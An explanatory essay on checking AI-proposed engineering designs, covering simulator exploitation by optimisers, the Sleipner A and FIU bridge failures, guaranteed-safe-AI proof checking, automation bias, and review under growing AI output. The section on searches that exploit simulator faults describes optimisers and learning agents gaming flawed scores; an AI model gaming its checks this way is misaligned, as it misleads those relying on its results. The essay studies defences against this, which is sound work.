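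The strongest evidence is the decision of the China Classification Society (CCS), which checks ships and offshore structures against technical rules. Yu and colleagues sent it their highest-scoring design, which had 91 points, with drawings and calculations for stability, motion, strength and moorings. The society's experts asked three rounds of questions, first about the reasons for the overall design and its stability in still water, then about strength and fatigue, and finally about the moorings and the platform's behaviour in extreme conditions. The society then granted approval in principle.

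The approval is an achievement for an automated design process, because outside experts examined the work and could have refused it. The system's detailed logs helped, since the team could trace each question to the calculation behind it. But a single approval can't show that the score predicts approval. A design that scored 70 might also have passed, but nobody submitted one. The team also revised the design during the review, so the version that CCS approved was not quite the one that had scored 91. Approval in principle covers only the concept, so the foundation still needs detailed design, inspection during fabrication and final certification.

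A proper test would send the society several designs from both sides of the threshold without telling its experts the scores, and record their first verdict before any revisions. Until someone runs such a test, the Automated Reviewer is best understood as a filter that saves time before expert review.

### Searches that exploit faults in the simulator

A search keeps designs that score well, including any that do so because the simulator is wrong. Ordinary errors make the winner of any long search look better than it is, but a systematic fault is more dangerous. If an unusual shape or motion makes the solver return an impossibly good answer, an optimiser that tries enough candidates will probably find it, and each later round will push further in that direction.

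*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) collects many early cases of evolutionary algorithms exploiting errors in simulators. In one, an algorithm had to control the brakes of a system that stops landing aircraft. It found that a large enough force overflowed the simulator's arithmetic and registered as almost zero, so a landing that would have destroyed the aircraft received a perfect score. In another, some simulated creatures evolved to swim by twitching small body parts so fast that rounding errors built up and pushed them through the water at impossible speeds.

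Learning systems have done the same with newer physics engines. In 2019 OpenAI trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek with movable boxes and ramps. Some hiders learned to exploit how the engine handled contact between objects and forced the ramps out of the playing area.

These cases are easy to spot because the results look absurd. A fault in an engineering solver might only make a joint seem 20% stronger than it is, and nobody would notice from the drawing. The floating wind system has two features that could let an automated search exploit errors like this. When a simulation fails to converge, the permitted corrections include loosening the solver's tolerance, which produces an answer but may make it less accurate. Human analysts do this too, often for good reasons, but an automated search may do it many times and will keep a design whose good result came from the looser setting.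 The size optimiser also uses a quick approximation, because running the full simulation for every candidate would take too long. Yu and colleagues don't report that the system exploited either feature, and a fixed list of corrections gives it less freedom than an agent that can rewrite its own simulation.

The main defence is to check the final design with a test that the search could not optimise against. Engineers can rerun the simulation with strict settings, a finer mesh and, ideally, a different solver. They can also vary the loads and material properties slightly, since a design that depends on a quirk of the simulator will often lose its advantage under small changes. But a second solver will not reveal an error caused by an assumption it shares with the first.

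### The loss of Sleipner A

An analysis can be dangerously wrong even without an optimiser to exploit its errors. On 23 August 1991, the concrete structure built to carry the Sleipner A gas platform sank in a fjord near Stavanger, Norway. It had 24 hollow cells and was meant to stand on the seabed in 82 metres of water. The builders were lowering it in the water to prepare for fitting the deck. At 05:49, when it was almost wholly submerged, people on board heard a loud bang, according to Lindberg's *Sleipner A GBS*. Water then came in faster than the pumps could remove it. All 14 people on board escaped uninjured, but the economic loss was about $700 million.

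The failure began in a tricell, a small triangular space where three of the round cells met. Water filled the tricells and pressed outward on their walls. The designers had calculated the forces by dividing the structure into 23,000 finite elements. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss*, investigators for the platform's owner, Statoil, found that the calculated shear forces in the area that failed were 53% of the correct values. They also found that the reinforcement was badly detailed and that nobody had designed the tricell joint separately. The joint had the same shear reinforcement as the walls between the cells.

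Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Failure of an Offshore Platform* explains that the failed wall had no stirrups, the steel loops that help concrete resist shear, because the analysis had underestimated the forces. Later tests showed that the wall would have withstood about 20 more metres of water if the stirrups had continued higher up the wall, or if another set of bars had been about half a metre longer.

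A code check could not have caught the error, because it would have used the same incorrect force values. If the real shear had been 150% of the permitted value, the check would have shown 80%, which appears to leave a reasonable margin.

A hand calculation could have caught the error. If a strip of wall spans a distance L between two supports and carries an even water pressure p, the total load is pL for each metre of height, and by symmetry each support carries pL/2. This holds for any mesh, so a computer result of about half that value should have made someone question the analysis. *NBC Number 06* (2016), a Ramsay Maunder Associates training exercise based on the Sleipner mistakes, adds that an engineer can often predict from experience where the critical sections will be.

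The evidence for this explanation is unusually good. The builder, Norwegian Contractors, reached the same main conclusion in its own inquiry, and a full-scale trial of eight test sections confirmed the causes, according to the Norwegian Petroleum Museum's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018). A more careful finite-element analysis after the accident predicted failure at a depth of 62 metres, close to the actual depth of about 65. The method could therefore have given the right answer, but the designers trusted a mesh that was too crude around the tricells.

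The mistake that Sleipner A's human designers made could do more damage in an automated process. They left steel out of one region because their analysis showed low forces there. A topology optimiser removes material wherever the solver shows low stress, so it will tend to make the part thin where the solver underestimates the stress. Estimating a few important forces without the solver is therefore more useful for an optimised design than for a conventional one with extra wall thickness, though reviewers may not do this.

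### Guaranteed safe AI

Even a good simulation examines only one case at a time. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that tests alone can't justify high confidence in a safety-critical system, because testers may fail to find the dangerous case. As a comparison, they note that about a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. They credit better theory for the later fall in the collapse rate to below 0.4% per decade, though better steel, building codes and inspections presumably helped too.

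"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" proposes three components for checking AI systems in general. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects in that model are acceptable. A verifier then produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the model. The certificate may be a proof that something never happens, or a proven upper limit on its probability. The weakest kind is an estimate that would converge on a correct limit given enough computing time. The same components would apply to a control system or a machine that an AI has designed.

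Suppose an AI proposes a controller for a pump that keeps a tank from overflowing. The tank is 3 metres high and has a floor area of 2 square metres. The controller starts the pump when a sensor reads 2.8 metres. The world model contains these assumptions:

- water flows in at no more than 10 litres a second;
- the sensor is wrong by no more than 2 cm;
- the pump starts within 5 seconds and then removes at least 12 litres a second.

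The specification requires the water to stay below 3 metres. When the sensor reads 2.8 metres, the true level is at most 2.82. The water rises by at most 5 mm a second, so it can rise another 2.5 cm before the pump starts. The level then falls, so it never exceeds 2.845 metres, however the inflow varies within its limit. Simulating a thousand rainy days would give less assurance, since they might not include the worst pattern of rain.

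Such a proof may be very hard to find for a complicated system, but it can still be easy to check. The proposal therefore has an untrusted AI system search for the proof and a small, well-tested program check it. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David "davidad" Dalrymple says a proof checker is much harder to game than a set of tests, because the proof has to cover all cases. The aircraft brake that passed by overflowing the simulator's arithmetic would need a proof that the real force stays within limits, and no such proof exists if the model describes the force correctly.

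Dalrymple designed his version of the proposal as a research programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. He wanted to use general-purpose AI to build specialised systems with guarantees, for tasks such as balancing an electricity grid. A "gatekeeper" would let an AI system's output through only after verifying it. ARIA (2024) quoted him as hoping for the kind of assurance people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

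The £59 million programme has changed since then. In November 2025 ARIA stopped a competition that would have given one organisation £18 million to develop the machine learning. Dalrymple had concluded that ordinary progress in AI would soon supply most of the necessary abilities. ARIA moved the money to tools for writing models and checking proofs. It also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, though the first-round projects continue. Nora Ammann took over as director in 2026, and Dalrymple became technical advisor. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* now lists eight cybersecurity projects, which share £22 million and will test whether AI can help prove properties of software and hardware in real use.

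There are good reasons to start with software. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann points to an earlier US military research programme in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a manned helicopter. The work of proving grew quickly with the size of the system, but AI may now reduce it. Starting with software also means that the Safeguarded AI programme's main results before it ends in late 2027 will probably concern code. They won't settle whether anyone can prove useful things about a bridge or a chemical plant.

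### Whether a proof can be better than its model

The most common objection is that a proof is about the model, and the model may be wrong. If a storm sends 15 litres a second into the tank, the pump can't keep up and the tank overflows, even though every step of the proof is correct. Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal only moves the problem, since someone now has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong.

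Andrew Dickson makes a similar case in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He compares the proposal with the models that structural engineers use to estimate forces and tolerances, and thinks its supporters hope for far stronger guarantees than such models can give. In his example, engineers could verify that the software on NASA's Perseverance Mars lander would run as designed, but this didn't guarantee the landing or rule out a faulty transistor.

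*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a model can be safe to rely on without being exact, as long as it includes everything that could really happen. It may include more. The tank model only sets an upper limit on the inflow, without predicting the rain, and the proof works for any inflow below that limit. Engineers can choose a cautious limit, though this means a larger pump. They can also add a monitor that switches the system to a safer mode if the real inflow exceeds the assumed limit. Or they can accept a guarantee that covers only a short period, then verify the system again before it continues.

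This answers the claim that only a perfect model would do. But no proof can show that the limits are right, so someone still has to study the rainfall, test the pump and ask what else could block the drain. The reply's best point is that engineers depend on such assumptions anyway, and with a formal model they at least have to write them down where others can challenge them.

The original analysis of Sleipner A used a reasonable theory of how concrete carries load, but solved its equations too crudely near the tricells. A proven limit on the solution's error would have exposed this problem. It would not have shown that the reinforcement was badly detailed unless the model had included the individual bars and how the concrete cracks around them.

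The specification can be wrong too. A proof that the water stays below 3 metres is of little use if the tank starts to leak at 2.5 metres. When the specification limits the probability of harm, somebody also has to choose the limit. Dalrymple and colleagues think society should ideally choose it by collective deliberation.

Ammann accepts much of the objection. She writes that as AI takes over the proving, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit carefully. The programme also funds tools to help them, for instance by finding hidden assumptions and awkward cases. An auditor would have a few numbers to check for the tank, but for the floating wind foundation would need a trustworthy limit on the force of breaking waves, which Yu and colleagues say their simulation can't resolve without physical tests in a wave basin or an extremely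 large amount of computation.

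## What expert reviewers catch, and who is responsible

A simulation or proof is only as reliable as its assumptions, so someone has to examine them before anyone builds the design. In engineering, reviewers who took no part in the design usually do this. They can catch serious mistakes, but only in the parts they examine, and AI tools now give them much more to examine in the same amount of time.

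### How an independent design review works

The Florida Department of Transportation (FDOT) has a written procedure for reviewing unusual bridges. NTSB's *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board on a bridge that passed such a review and then fell, describes it in detail. The main steps are:

1. The reviewer receives the drawings, the design criteria and the planned order of construction.
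2. The reviewer builds a separate model and recalculates the results. If the designer used a refined method such as finite-element analysis, the reviewer has to use a different program or method.
3. The reviewer checks the drawings against the design codes, looks for conflicts with things like buried pipes, and asks whether a contractor could actually build the bridge.
4. The reviewer sends written comments, and the designer answers each one. When the plans are 90% complete, the reviewer supplies the full list of comments and answers, with a letter naming anything unresolved.
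5. When the plans are complete, the reviewer signs and seals a certificate that the designer has dealt with every comment and that the design complies with the rules.

A reviewer of an AI-proposed design also needs the specification that people gave the system and a record of the checks the system ran, such as the logs that supported the floating wind foundation's approval.

FDOT's manual requires reviewers to do more than check the designer's calculations. A reviewer who follows another engineer's arithmetic tends to accept the assumptions behind it, such as which loads act and which joints matter. Starting from the drawings requires the reviewer to make those assumptions independently, so they may differ from the designer's. A second model of Sleipner A, built from the drawings, would probably have revealed that the first model underestimated the shear forces by nearly half.

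A second AI system may be a less independent reviewer than it appears. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which Kim and colleagues tested more than 350 language models and found that different models often make the same errors. The overlap was especially high among larger and more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. If two models both approve a bracket, they may have made the same mistake.

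### The Florida International University bridge

On 15 March 2018, a footbridge under construction at Florida International University (FIU) in Miami collapsed onto a road still open to traffic. One construction worker and five people in vehicles died. FIGG Bridge Engineers had designed the 174-foot span as a concrete truss, with a single row of diagonal and vertical members between the deck and a canopy. This type of bridge was new to Florida, so the state's Department of Transportation (FDOT) required an independent review.

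The failure happened at the north end, where the last diagonal and the last vertical met the deck. The diagonal rose at only about 32 degrees, so the force in it pushed the joint toward the end of the deck. FIGG had miscalculated both the load on this joint and its strength. According to the trade magazine ENR, the NTSB calculated that the load was nearly twice the designers' figure.

The mistake about strength was more subtle. With the values FIGG chose, the design code's formula for resistance to sliding comes down to

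resistance = strength of the steel crossing the joint + force pressing the joint together

before a final safety reduction. The bridge's own weight supplies part of the pressing force, and FIGG multiplied that weight by 1.25. Engineers do this to be cautious when weight is a load that the structure must carry, but here it made the joint look stronger. The Federal Highway Administration recommends a factor of 0.9 for this calculation and considers 1.0 the highest that anyone could reasonably justify.

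A reviewer who recalculated the joint could have found either mistake, but Louis Berger, the firm that did the review, never did so. The firm used a different finite-element program, as the manual required, and modelled the finished bridge as a single structure. It calculated the forces in the members but left out the joints and the stages of construction, and the bridge later failed at a joint while it was being built.

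The reason was largely time and money. Louis Berger first offered to do the review for $110,000, while two competitors bid $85,000 and $63,000. Louis Berger then agreed to do the same work for $61,000, in 7 weeks instead of 10. Its engineer told investigators that he had initially suggested analysing the joints, but that he and the designer had not agreed on the budget and time for it. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had changed the contract to match the smaller review.

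Several other safeguards failed. FIGG had planned for another of its own offices to do the review and had budgeted nothing for an outside firm. FDOT had never qualified Louis Berger to review complex concrete bridges and had turned down an application from the firm in 2013. However, a data error put Louis Berger on the department's online list of qualified firms. FDOT also agreed to let the project submit its 90% superstructure plans without the reviewer's documents. Louis Berger nevertheless sealed certificates stating that the plans complied with state and federal requirements.

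Louis Berger was independent in that it had no part in the design. But FIGG selected it, negotiated its fee and set its deadline, which gave Louis Berger a reason to do less. The codes cited in the manual required the reviewer to consider construction stages, but no rule specifically required the reviewer to check every joint. The NTSB concluded that such a rule, applied by a qualified reviewer, might have prevented the collapse.

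Nobody independent reviewed the attempted repair either, and NTSB includes the engineer's failure to get that review in its summary of the causes. The joint had cracked badly in the days before the collapse, and on the day of the collapse a crew retightened steel rods inside the diagonal, probably to press the joint together. Because of the diagonal's angle, each tonne of added pressing force came with about 1.6 tonnes of added horizontal push (1/tan 32°). With the friction factor FIGG had used in its design, a tonne of pressing force adds only a tonne of resistance to sliding, so the repair made the joint more likely to slide.

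Anyone who relies on a sealed certificate therefore needs to know what the reviewer did not check. This matters even more for an AI-proposed design, because its weak points may be where reviewers used to ordinary designs have not learned to look.

### Automation bias

Reviewers also have to guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output because a machine produced it. This bias can lead an engineer to follow a wrong recommendation (an error of commission) or to overlook a problem the machine did not flag (an error of omission).

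Much of the evidence comes from aviation and medicine. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored a simulated cockpit. Those without a computer aid noticed 97% of certain events, while those whose aid failed to announce the same events noticed 59%.

Experts make similar errors. In a 2023 experiment led by Thomas Dratsch, 27 radiologists classified mammograms after seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced group got 20% right and the most experienced 46%. The experiment did not measure their accuracy without a suggestion.

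A 2025 trial led by Ihsan Qazi had a better comparison group. The researchers asked 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with some training in AI, to diagnose written cases with advice from a language model. One group, which received some advice with planted errors, scored 73%, against 85% for doctors whose advice contained no planted errors.

Tan cites a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, which found that automation bias affects both novices and experts and that training alone does not prevent it. In a 2021 study that Tan also cites, explanations from an AI system made people more likely to accept its recommendations, whether or not they were correct. Accountability seems more promising. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked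 more and showed less automation bias.

Studies in engineering have mostly looked at how well people design with AI help. In an experiment published in 2021, Zhang, Raina, Cagan and McComb gave some design teams a deep-learning assistant and abruptly changed the design problem partway through. The assistant improved the weaker teams' results before the change but worsened the stronger teams' results both before and after. That assistant was far more limited than current systems, so the result is mainly a warning that advice can hurt people who would have done well without it.

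People who learn a field with AI may later find it harder to review AI-written work in it. Bodkin and colleagues describe randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) with developers who were learning an unfamiliar programming library. The developers who used AI understood the library less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and on average they did not work significantly faster.

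Few published experiments measure how many faults engineers find in AI-proposed designs. To test this directly, researchers could give licensed engineers a mix of sound designs and designs with known faults, such as a missing load case or a joint with too little steel, and tell only some of the engineers that an AI system had produced the designs. The researchers would then count the faults each group found and the sound designs it rejected. The second count matters because reviewers can also be too suspicious, as many of the students in the drone study may have been.

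Without such experiments, some of the evidence comes from individual cases. Gass's *Prudent AI Integration in Technical Decision-Making* describes how a designer checked an AI tool's advice on wiring two heat pumps in a house. The tool suggested copper wire of a size usually limited to 20 amps, although the label on the larger unit called for a circuit of at least 22 amps. It sometimes proposed a single-pole breaker for a 240-volt circuit, which needs a two-pole one, and it didn't mention that the wire had to be suitable for wet places. The designer found these problems by comparing the advice with the manufacturer's label and the US electrical code.

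The case shows that a written standard gives a reviewer something firm to check against, but not how many faults the designer missed. Gass faults the tool for not always adding a 25% allowance to the label's minimum current, but this criticism is doubtful because manufacturers normally include that allowance in the figure. An experiment with planted faults would avoid this problem because the researchers would know the right answers in advance.

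### When output grows faster than review

The effects of AI increasing the number of designs are easiest to see in software, because companies keep detailed records of who reviewed each change. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that colleagues normally review before merging.

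The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then, about 90% of pull requests carried its label for AI-authored work, and each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests as before. Automated reviewers now covered a larger share of changes than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment.

Yet the share of changes that developers later undid stayed flat, as did the rate of fixes after merging. This is evidence against the fear that less human review would quickly lead to much more broken software. Automated review and testing may have caught as much as people had, or many of the old human reviews may not have caught much.

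But a revert happens only after somebody notices a problem and traces it to a particular change. Security holes, rare failures and code that will be hard to modify can remain for years without leading to a revert. If fewer people read the code closely, they may also notice fewer problems, which would keep the revert rate down. Even if the rate stays flat, total failures rise as output grows. If developers revert 1% of changes, going from 1,000 changes to 2,000 raises reverts from 10 to 20. The rate also doesn't measure how serious the problems were.

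The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools and encouraged people to experiment with them, so its results probably show what happens under favourable conditions. The researchers also did not randomly assign who would use AI. Software companies can usually undo a bad change within minutes, so a low revert rate in software offers little reassurance to someone approving a bridge.

Evidence from open-source projects is mixed on how closely people review AI-written code. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without any explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of a project's code got approval faster, and with less scrutiny, than its core members. But in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from four of the five agents studied drew more comments on average than human ones, although agents' changes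 also merged faster. Some reviewers evidently do engage with AI-written code, but the number of comments is a poor measure of care because a confusing change attracts more questions than a clear one.

Adding an AI reviewer does not necessarily reduce the total work. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) compares projects that adopted GitHub's Copilot Reviewer with projects that did not. People submitted more pull requests just after adoption, then fewer than in the comparison projects. Pull requests from bots grew in number and size.

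AI laboratories are under the same pressure. Bodkin and colleagues analysed leading open-source AI projects and found that the amount of code had increased while human review comments per line had fallen. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who writes that he barely looks at raw code any more. They argue that the volume of AI output could overwhelm reviewers long before any single piece becomes too hard for an expert to understand.

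### Choosing what people should review

One approach is to require a person to review every AI contribution, since any of them might contain a serious fault. Tan calls this conservative but incomplete. Reviewing everything does not in itself create a record of what the reviewer checked or against which specification, and for some tasks an exact automated check is more reliable than a tired person.

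Tan, an engineer at Queen's University Belfast, would instead divide a project into small units of work and choose a method for each:

- If an established program already does the job and AI would add nothing useful, engineers keep using that program.
- If AI cannot help, or the rules forbid it, people do the work alone.
- If AI can help but nobody may use its output as the final product, a person does the work with clearly labelled AI advice.
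- If AI may produce the final product and a reliable automated check exists, the project accepts any output that passes.
- If no exact check exists but the same task recurs often, the project accepts output that scores above a threshold, after engineers have measured the error rate on a sample.
- In all other cases, an authorised person accepts or rejects each AI draft.

To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of accepted outputs are wrong, engineers would need 299 independent examples with no errors, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. A one-off bridge doesn't provide enough examples to measure an error rate this way.

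Tan also works out when automated acceptance would be better than the process it replaces. In simplified notation, the improvement in the chance of getting a satisfactory result is

improvement ≥ a × (h − e − s)

Here a is the share of cases in which the check accepts the AI's output, and h is the old process's error rate on those same cases. Among the accepted outputs, e is the share that break the written specification, and s is the share that meet it but fail to do what people need.

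Suppose the check accepts 80% of outputs, the old process would get 3% of those cases wrong, e is 0.5% and s is 1%. The improvement is then at least 0.8 × (3 − 0.5 − 1) = 1.2 percentage points. But a check may accept mostly easy cases, where people seldom made mistakes. If the old process would have got only 1% of them wrong, the lower bound falls to −0.4 percentage points, which no longer guarantees an improvement. The bound also holds only if people handle the rejected cases as well as they did before, and they may not once they have seen the AI's attempt.

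Tan tried the method on the structural analysis of a wing spar, the main beam inside a wing. The work had 17 units. In one, an automated check decided whether to accept the AI's geometry. Conventional programs handled six units, and a person judged AI drafts in four and made the decisions with AI advice in the other six. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the program that generated the geometry, which passed all 23 checks on the first attempt. Tan had earlier tested the checking program on 32 cases, including deliberately altered designs, and it gave the expected answer every time.

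The highest stress that counted in the flange, the flat outer strip of the spar, was 246.5 megapascals, 53% of the stress at which the metal would yield. Many reviewers would have accepted that margin. But the stress had been 182.6 megapascals on a coarser mesh, and Tan had decided in advance that a result must change by no more than 5% between meshes. The system therefore did not pass the result and referred it to a person.

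The instability came from a fault in the rule. Tan had expected unreliable stresses where the spar was clamped and had excluded that region, but the peak stress moved to the opposite end, where the load entered, which the rule did not exclude. Because the rule was fixed in advance, nobody could quietly adjust it to get a pass, which is a strength of the method. However, this was a single demonstration in which Tan wrote the framework, approved the criteria and acted as the reviewer. It provides no evidence on whether the method finds more faults than ordinary review.

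Tan also recognises a risk in dividing up the work. If reviewers look only at what the automated checks leave out, anything that falls between the two goes unchecked. This happened with the FIU joint, where the reviewer had modelled the members but nobody outside FIGG had checked how they connected. A project that divides its reviews should therefore make one person responsible for the joints between units, both physical joints and the points where one program's output becomes another's input.

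Reviewers also need the power to stop work. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, distinguishes an advisory review, after which rejected work can still go ahead, from a gate, where a rejection blocks the next step. FDOT's 90% certificate was meant to be a gate, but the project continued without it.

Bodkin and colleagues propose examining the team as well as its work. In their comprehension audits, independent auditors choose an important piece of AI research work and ask the team responsible to explain it without AI help. The team must thoroughly understand the work's design and behaviour, but need not explain the inner workings of a neural network better than the rest of the industry can. If the team fails, work on that piece stops until the team members can show that they understand it.

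Such audits would be better at finding a widespread problem than a single fault. If a team does not understand 20% of its work, auditors who pick ten pieces at random have an 89% chance of finding at least one that the team does not understand. If a single change in 1,000 is dangerous, ten audits have only a 1% chance of including it. The proposal is therefore a useful addition to technical review but could not replace it. Bodkin and colleagues also have not shown that teams that pass an audit later make fewer mistakes.

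### Who answers for the design

In the United States, a licensed engineer in responsible charge answers for the engineering work they seal. Florida's rules, which NTSB quotes, describe responsible charge as a degree of control over decisions. The engineer must personally make any decision that could affect public health, safety or welfare, or approve it before anyone carries it out, and must consider the alternatives. NTSB also reads the rules as giving FIGG's engineer the authority to close the road under the FIU bridge, so responsible charge includes the power to stop an activity.

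An AI system can propose decisions under this rule. But when an agent makes a thousand connected choices, an engineer who reviews only the finished drawings may not know which choices affected safety or what the alternatives were.

The Board of Ethical Review of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) considered a simpler version of this problem in a 2024 opinion. An engineer had used AI-assisted drafting software to produce plans for groundwater infrastructure and given them only a cursory review. The client found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features that local rules required. The board did not object to the use of AI itself but concluded that the engineer had failed to maintain responsible charge.

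The opinion is advisory. Legal 500's *Reasonable Control* (2026), an article about American architects, compares it with positions from the National Council of Architectural Registration Boards (NCARB) and the Interorganizational Council on Regulation (ICOR), which covers several design professions. The documents differ in legal force, but under all of them AI does not displace professional judgement or responsibility, and a qualified person must review its output in a way that suits the work. They do not set a single binding verification method for architects nationwide or specify how many calculations an architect should repeat.

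Britain has no general equivalent of the American engineer's seal. Its Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2015 place duties on anyone who, in the course of business, prepares or modifies a design or instructs someone under their control to do so. Designers must eliminate foreseeable risks to health and safety as far as is reasonably practicable. Since only people and organisations can hold these duties, a firm that uses an AI system to produce its drawings would presumably still be the designer in law. British standards also require a separate organisation to check the designs of the most complex structures on major roads.

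Once the European Union AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems apply, providers will have to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what the systems can and cannot do. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't specify how much understanding is enough. The Act also mentions automation bias. Many design tools may not count as high-risk, in which case the manufacturer's ordinary duty to make a safe product would matter more.

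Making one person responsible can improve safety because people check more carefully when they expect to answer for a decision. But this works only if the person has the time, information and authority to act. The FIU reviewer sealed the certificates and risked professional consequences, but still left the joints out of the review. A company that doubles its engineers' output without giving its reviewers more hours cannot expect them to check each design as carefully just because they must sign it.

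### Sealing a design without an explanation

Engineers have long sealed work that depends on tools they do not fully understand. Few of them could explain every line of code in a finite-element program. Legal 500 reasons similarly that an architect need not understand every internal operation of an AI tool, but should be able to test the output, recognise its limits and withhold approval when confidence is not justified.

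Being unable to explain the design itself is more serious. An engineer may have no idea why the software put a curve in one place rather than another on the Goddard telescope bracket. She can still calculate the stresses with a separate program, load the part until it breaks, and compare it with a conventional bracket. She then knows what the bracket does and when it will fail, which seems enough for her to take responsibility for it within the conditions she has tested.

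If someone proposed using the Sussex tone-recognition circuit in a lift's safety system, an engineer would not know which untested conditions might make it fail, however much authority she had over the project. She could properly seal a system containing the circuit only if something she did understand, such as a mechanical brake, kept passengers safe whatever the circuit did.

A stricter rule that let engineers seal only what they can explain would exclude parts like the bracket, even though there is good independent evidence for them. People can also explain a design fluently and still be wrong about it.

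It would be better to require the engineer to predict how the design behaves. Before she seals it, a colleague could choose a load that nobody has simulated and ask her, without AI help, roughly where the part would fail and at what force. They could then test the part under that load. If her predictions are poor, she does not yet know the design well enough to take responsibility for it, even if it scored well.

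## What testing in stages can prove

An engineer who can predict where a bracket will break may still not know how thousands of copies will hold up over decades of public use, in varied weather and with different installers. Engineers usually find this out through staged testing. They put the design into use at increasing scale, and take each step only if the results so far are good enough.

### From one part to general use

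Suppose a city wants to hang street lamps from a light bracket that an AI system has proposed. It might go through these stages:

1. For the component test, a laboratory loads ten brackets until they break and leaves others in salt spray.
2. For the prototype, engineers put up one complete lamp, with its pole and wiring, in a fenced yard.
3. In the pilot, the city installs ten lamps on streets where an inspector can visit each one every week.
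4. In the limited release, ordinary crews install 100 lamps in two districts, while the rest of the city keeps the old bracket.
5. In general use, the city fits the bracket wherever a lamp needs replacing, and other cities can buy it.

The early tests can be harsh because nobody is standing under the lamp. The later ones add conditions that are hard to reproduce in a laboratory, such as lorries clipping the pole and crews overtightening the bolts.

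The city should write down the rule for moving to the next stage before it sees any results, because people who want a project to go ahead can find an excuse for almost any single failure. The rule has to define a failure and state how much use without one is enough. An adequate rule would be "No cracked brackets in 100 unit-years, with every bracket inspected", where a unit-year is one bracket in use for one year. "No serious problems so far" is too vague, since somebody can always argue that a problem wasn't serious.

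The city also needs a rule for stopping. Suppose it approved the bracket on the claim that no more than 1 in 1,000 fails each year, and now has 1,000 in use. If the claim is true, the city should expect at most about one failure a year, and four or more in only about 2% of years. If the real rate is five times higher, the chance of four or more failures in the first year is nearly three-quarters. Withdrawing the bracket if four fail within a year would therefore seldom reject a good design and would usually catch a bad one. Since a falling lamp can kill someone, the city should also stop new installations after the first failure until engineers have found the cause.

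To carry out such a rule, the city needs to know where every bracket is, keep a stock of the old type, and give someone the authority to order the removal. The city may also be able to stop using the design only in certain conditions. In May 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to fix the way its cars handle construction sites, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. Federal data showed no Waymo crashes connected with freeway construction in Phoenix, so the company seems to have acted there before anyone got hurt.

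### Rocket engines designed by software

A series of rocket engines from LEAP 71, an engineering company in Dubai, illustrates the early stages of testing. The company's program, Noyron, turns requirements such as thrust into the full geometry of an engine, using physics and engineering rules that its developers built in.

The first engine burned kerosene with liquid oxygen. A German company printed it in a copper alloy, according to *LEAP 71’s AI-Designed Rocket Engine Passes First Hot Fire Test*, and it was tested in June 2024 at a site in England. The site's notice, AEL's *LOX/Kerosene engine test for LEAP71* (2024), reports a long burn at 5 kilonewtons of thrust, enough to lift about half a tonne. The University of Sheffield, which prepared the engine for the test, says the engine was designed without human intervention. But it also says its team gave LEAP 71 practical feedback while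 the company was developing Noyron, so human experience reached the design through that program.

The next engine was an aerospike, in which the exhaust flows around a central spike instead of through a bell-shaped nozzle. The spike sits in gas at about 3,500°C and needs its own cooling channels. Fraunhofer, the German research organisation that heat-treated the metal, reports that this engine also fired on the first attempt. LEAP 71 then tested two 20-kilonewton methane engines, one with a bell nozzle and the other an aerospike. 3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 Tests AI-Generated 20 kN Methalox Rocket Engines* gives the time from specification to ignition as under three weeks.

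The test site's notice is good evidence that the first engine ran, but most of the other details come from LEAP 71 and its partners. All four engines were prototypes. A successful firing shows that an engine did not melt or burst under the conditions of that test. LEAP 71 intends the larger engines for orbital rockets. Every copy of such an engine must also survive the vibration of launch and work with the rest of the vehicle. The evolved antenna on NASA's ST5 satellites went from a test chamber to use in orbit, but only a few of the antennas flew.

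### How much a clean record proves

If each bracket has a probability p of failing in a given year, and brackets fail independently, the chance of seeing no failures in n unit-years is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is high, a long clean record would be a surprising piece of luck. To find the highest p that the record leaves plausible at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n

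The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The results for three sizes of trial are:

| Unit-years without a failure | Highest plausible chance of failure per year |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 100 | 2.95% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |

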